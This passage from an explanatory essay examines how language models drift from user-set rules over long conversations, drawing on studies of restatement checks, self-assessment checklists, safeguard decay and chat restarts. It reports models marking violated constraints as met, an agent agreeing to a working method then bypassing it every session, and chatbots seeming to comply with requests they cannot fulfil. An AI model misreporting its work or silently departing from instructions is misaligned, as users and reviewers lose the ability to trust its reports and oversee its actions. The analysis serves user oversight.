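The measured size of the problem depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Opus found, the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters found a violation in 36.6% of the proposals they read from these conversations, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. The pressure to improve a proposal evidently led to more violations.

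The results allow a simple calculation of what a correct recital is worth. It should raise the user's confidence in proportion to

P(correct recital | model complies) / P(correct recital | model doesn't comply).

All 1,423 final restatements that weren't cut off passed Kruthof's accuracy threshold, whether or not the proposal complied. Passing therefore gave no evidence of compliance, and a user who thought there was a 30% chance of a violation before the check should still have thought so afterwards. A failed restatement would be more informative, because it could mean that the rule had dropped out of the context. That makes a repeat-back check reasonable after compaction, when the user wants to know whether a rule is still in the context.

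Asking the models to assess their own work was no more useful. Kruthof's instructions required a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Across five of the models, a judge found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint. The models listed the constraint in 229 of those cases, marked it as met in 223 and flagged no departures. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that people tend to think less about information that is easy to read, so a neat checklist might discourage a user from checking the proposal.

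The question can still work as a reminder. When Kruthof had the models revisit the brief after the second and fourth turns, the rate of violations despite correct recall fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Users may do better asking a model to check its answer than asking it about the rule. In two-turn tests, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) followed each answer with a neutral message such as "can you double-check that?". Compliant answers stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time, and many noncompliant ones became compliant. But with the GLM model, correct answers deteriorated and violations persisted. Users who don't know how their model reacts can't safely assume the second answer is better.

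An AI's promises about how it will work are even harder to check from its text. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told agents to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions, then bypassed the instruction each time. The log of its actions showed this, but nine people who read only the written output didn't identify any of the 15 sessions in which an agent had complied.

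Shin cites a theorem, the data processing inequality, to argue that no reader could detect the gap from text alone. But the theorem shows only that a reader can't get more information about the actions than the text contains, not that the text contains none. Although the models were fairly old, the experiment supports looking at the log when the method matters. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to about 75%.

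### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken behaviour that developers trained into a model. Users can restate their own rules, but they may not know about the trained behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might refer someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

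OpenAI has since put the reliability of an updated GPT-5 at over 95% in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from the company's own tests of difficult cases. Without the starting rates, the 50% and 16% improvements don't show how many unsafe answers remain.

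In July 2026, OpenAI also reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. Developers may therefore be able to use training to reduce some of the problems that users work around.

### What a restart can hide

When a user restarts a chat to stop old text from influencing the model, the new chat may also leave out warning signs in that text. Someone may show signs of distress in one chat and make a related request in another, where it looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's May 2026 update addresses this risk by letting ChatGPT use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. Each summary is in effect a handoff note that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In the company's tests across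 several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

Restarts can also mislead people who review ordinary work. A manager who reads only the final session may see a clean exchange and miss earlier failed attempts or a withdrawn approval. Alter gives a similar example from workplaces where staff share one login to save time, so the records attribute work to the wrong person.

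A restart usually hides the record without destroying it, because most programs keep old conversations for at least some time. But a reviewer has to know that an earlier session exists to look for it. A reference to that session in the handoff would make it easier to find.

### People who have no workaround

People can have a need without developing a workaround for it. Alter's conditions for a workaround include being able to imagine one and carry it out. A beginner who doesn't know that the program resends old messages to the model, for example, has no reason to open a new chat when an old mistake returns. Alter also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried.

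Beginners also tend to check less. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites research showing that first-time users of GitHub Copilot over-relied on it more often than experienced users did, and that novices accepted code they didn't understand. Some programmers check code only by asking the model to explain it, but the explanation may be wrong too, which is the same weakness a repeat-back check has.

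Chatbots don't reliably correct such misunderstandings. When WildChat users asked for something the chatbot couldn't do, it explicitly refused in only a minority of the conversations researchers labelled. Among the most common misunderstandings, refusals were rarest where the model could most easily appear to comply.

Missing oversight therefore probably hurts novices most, although none of these studies measures this over long conversations. Experienced users spend time on handoffs and checks, while beginners may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that people can learn to monitor and plan better, but training helps only those who take it. A program that displayed the active rules, or suggested a new chat when old text seemed to cause trouble, could also help people who wouldn't think to ask.
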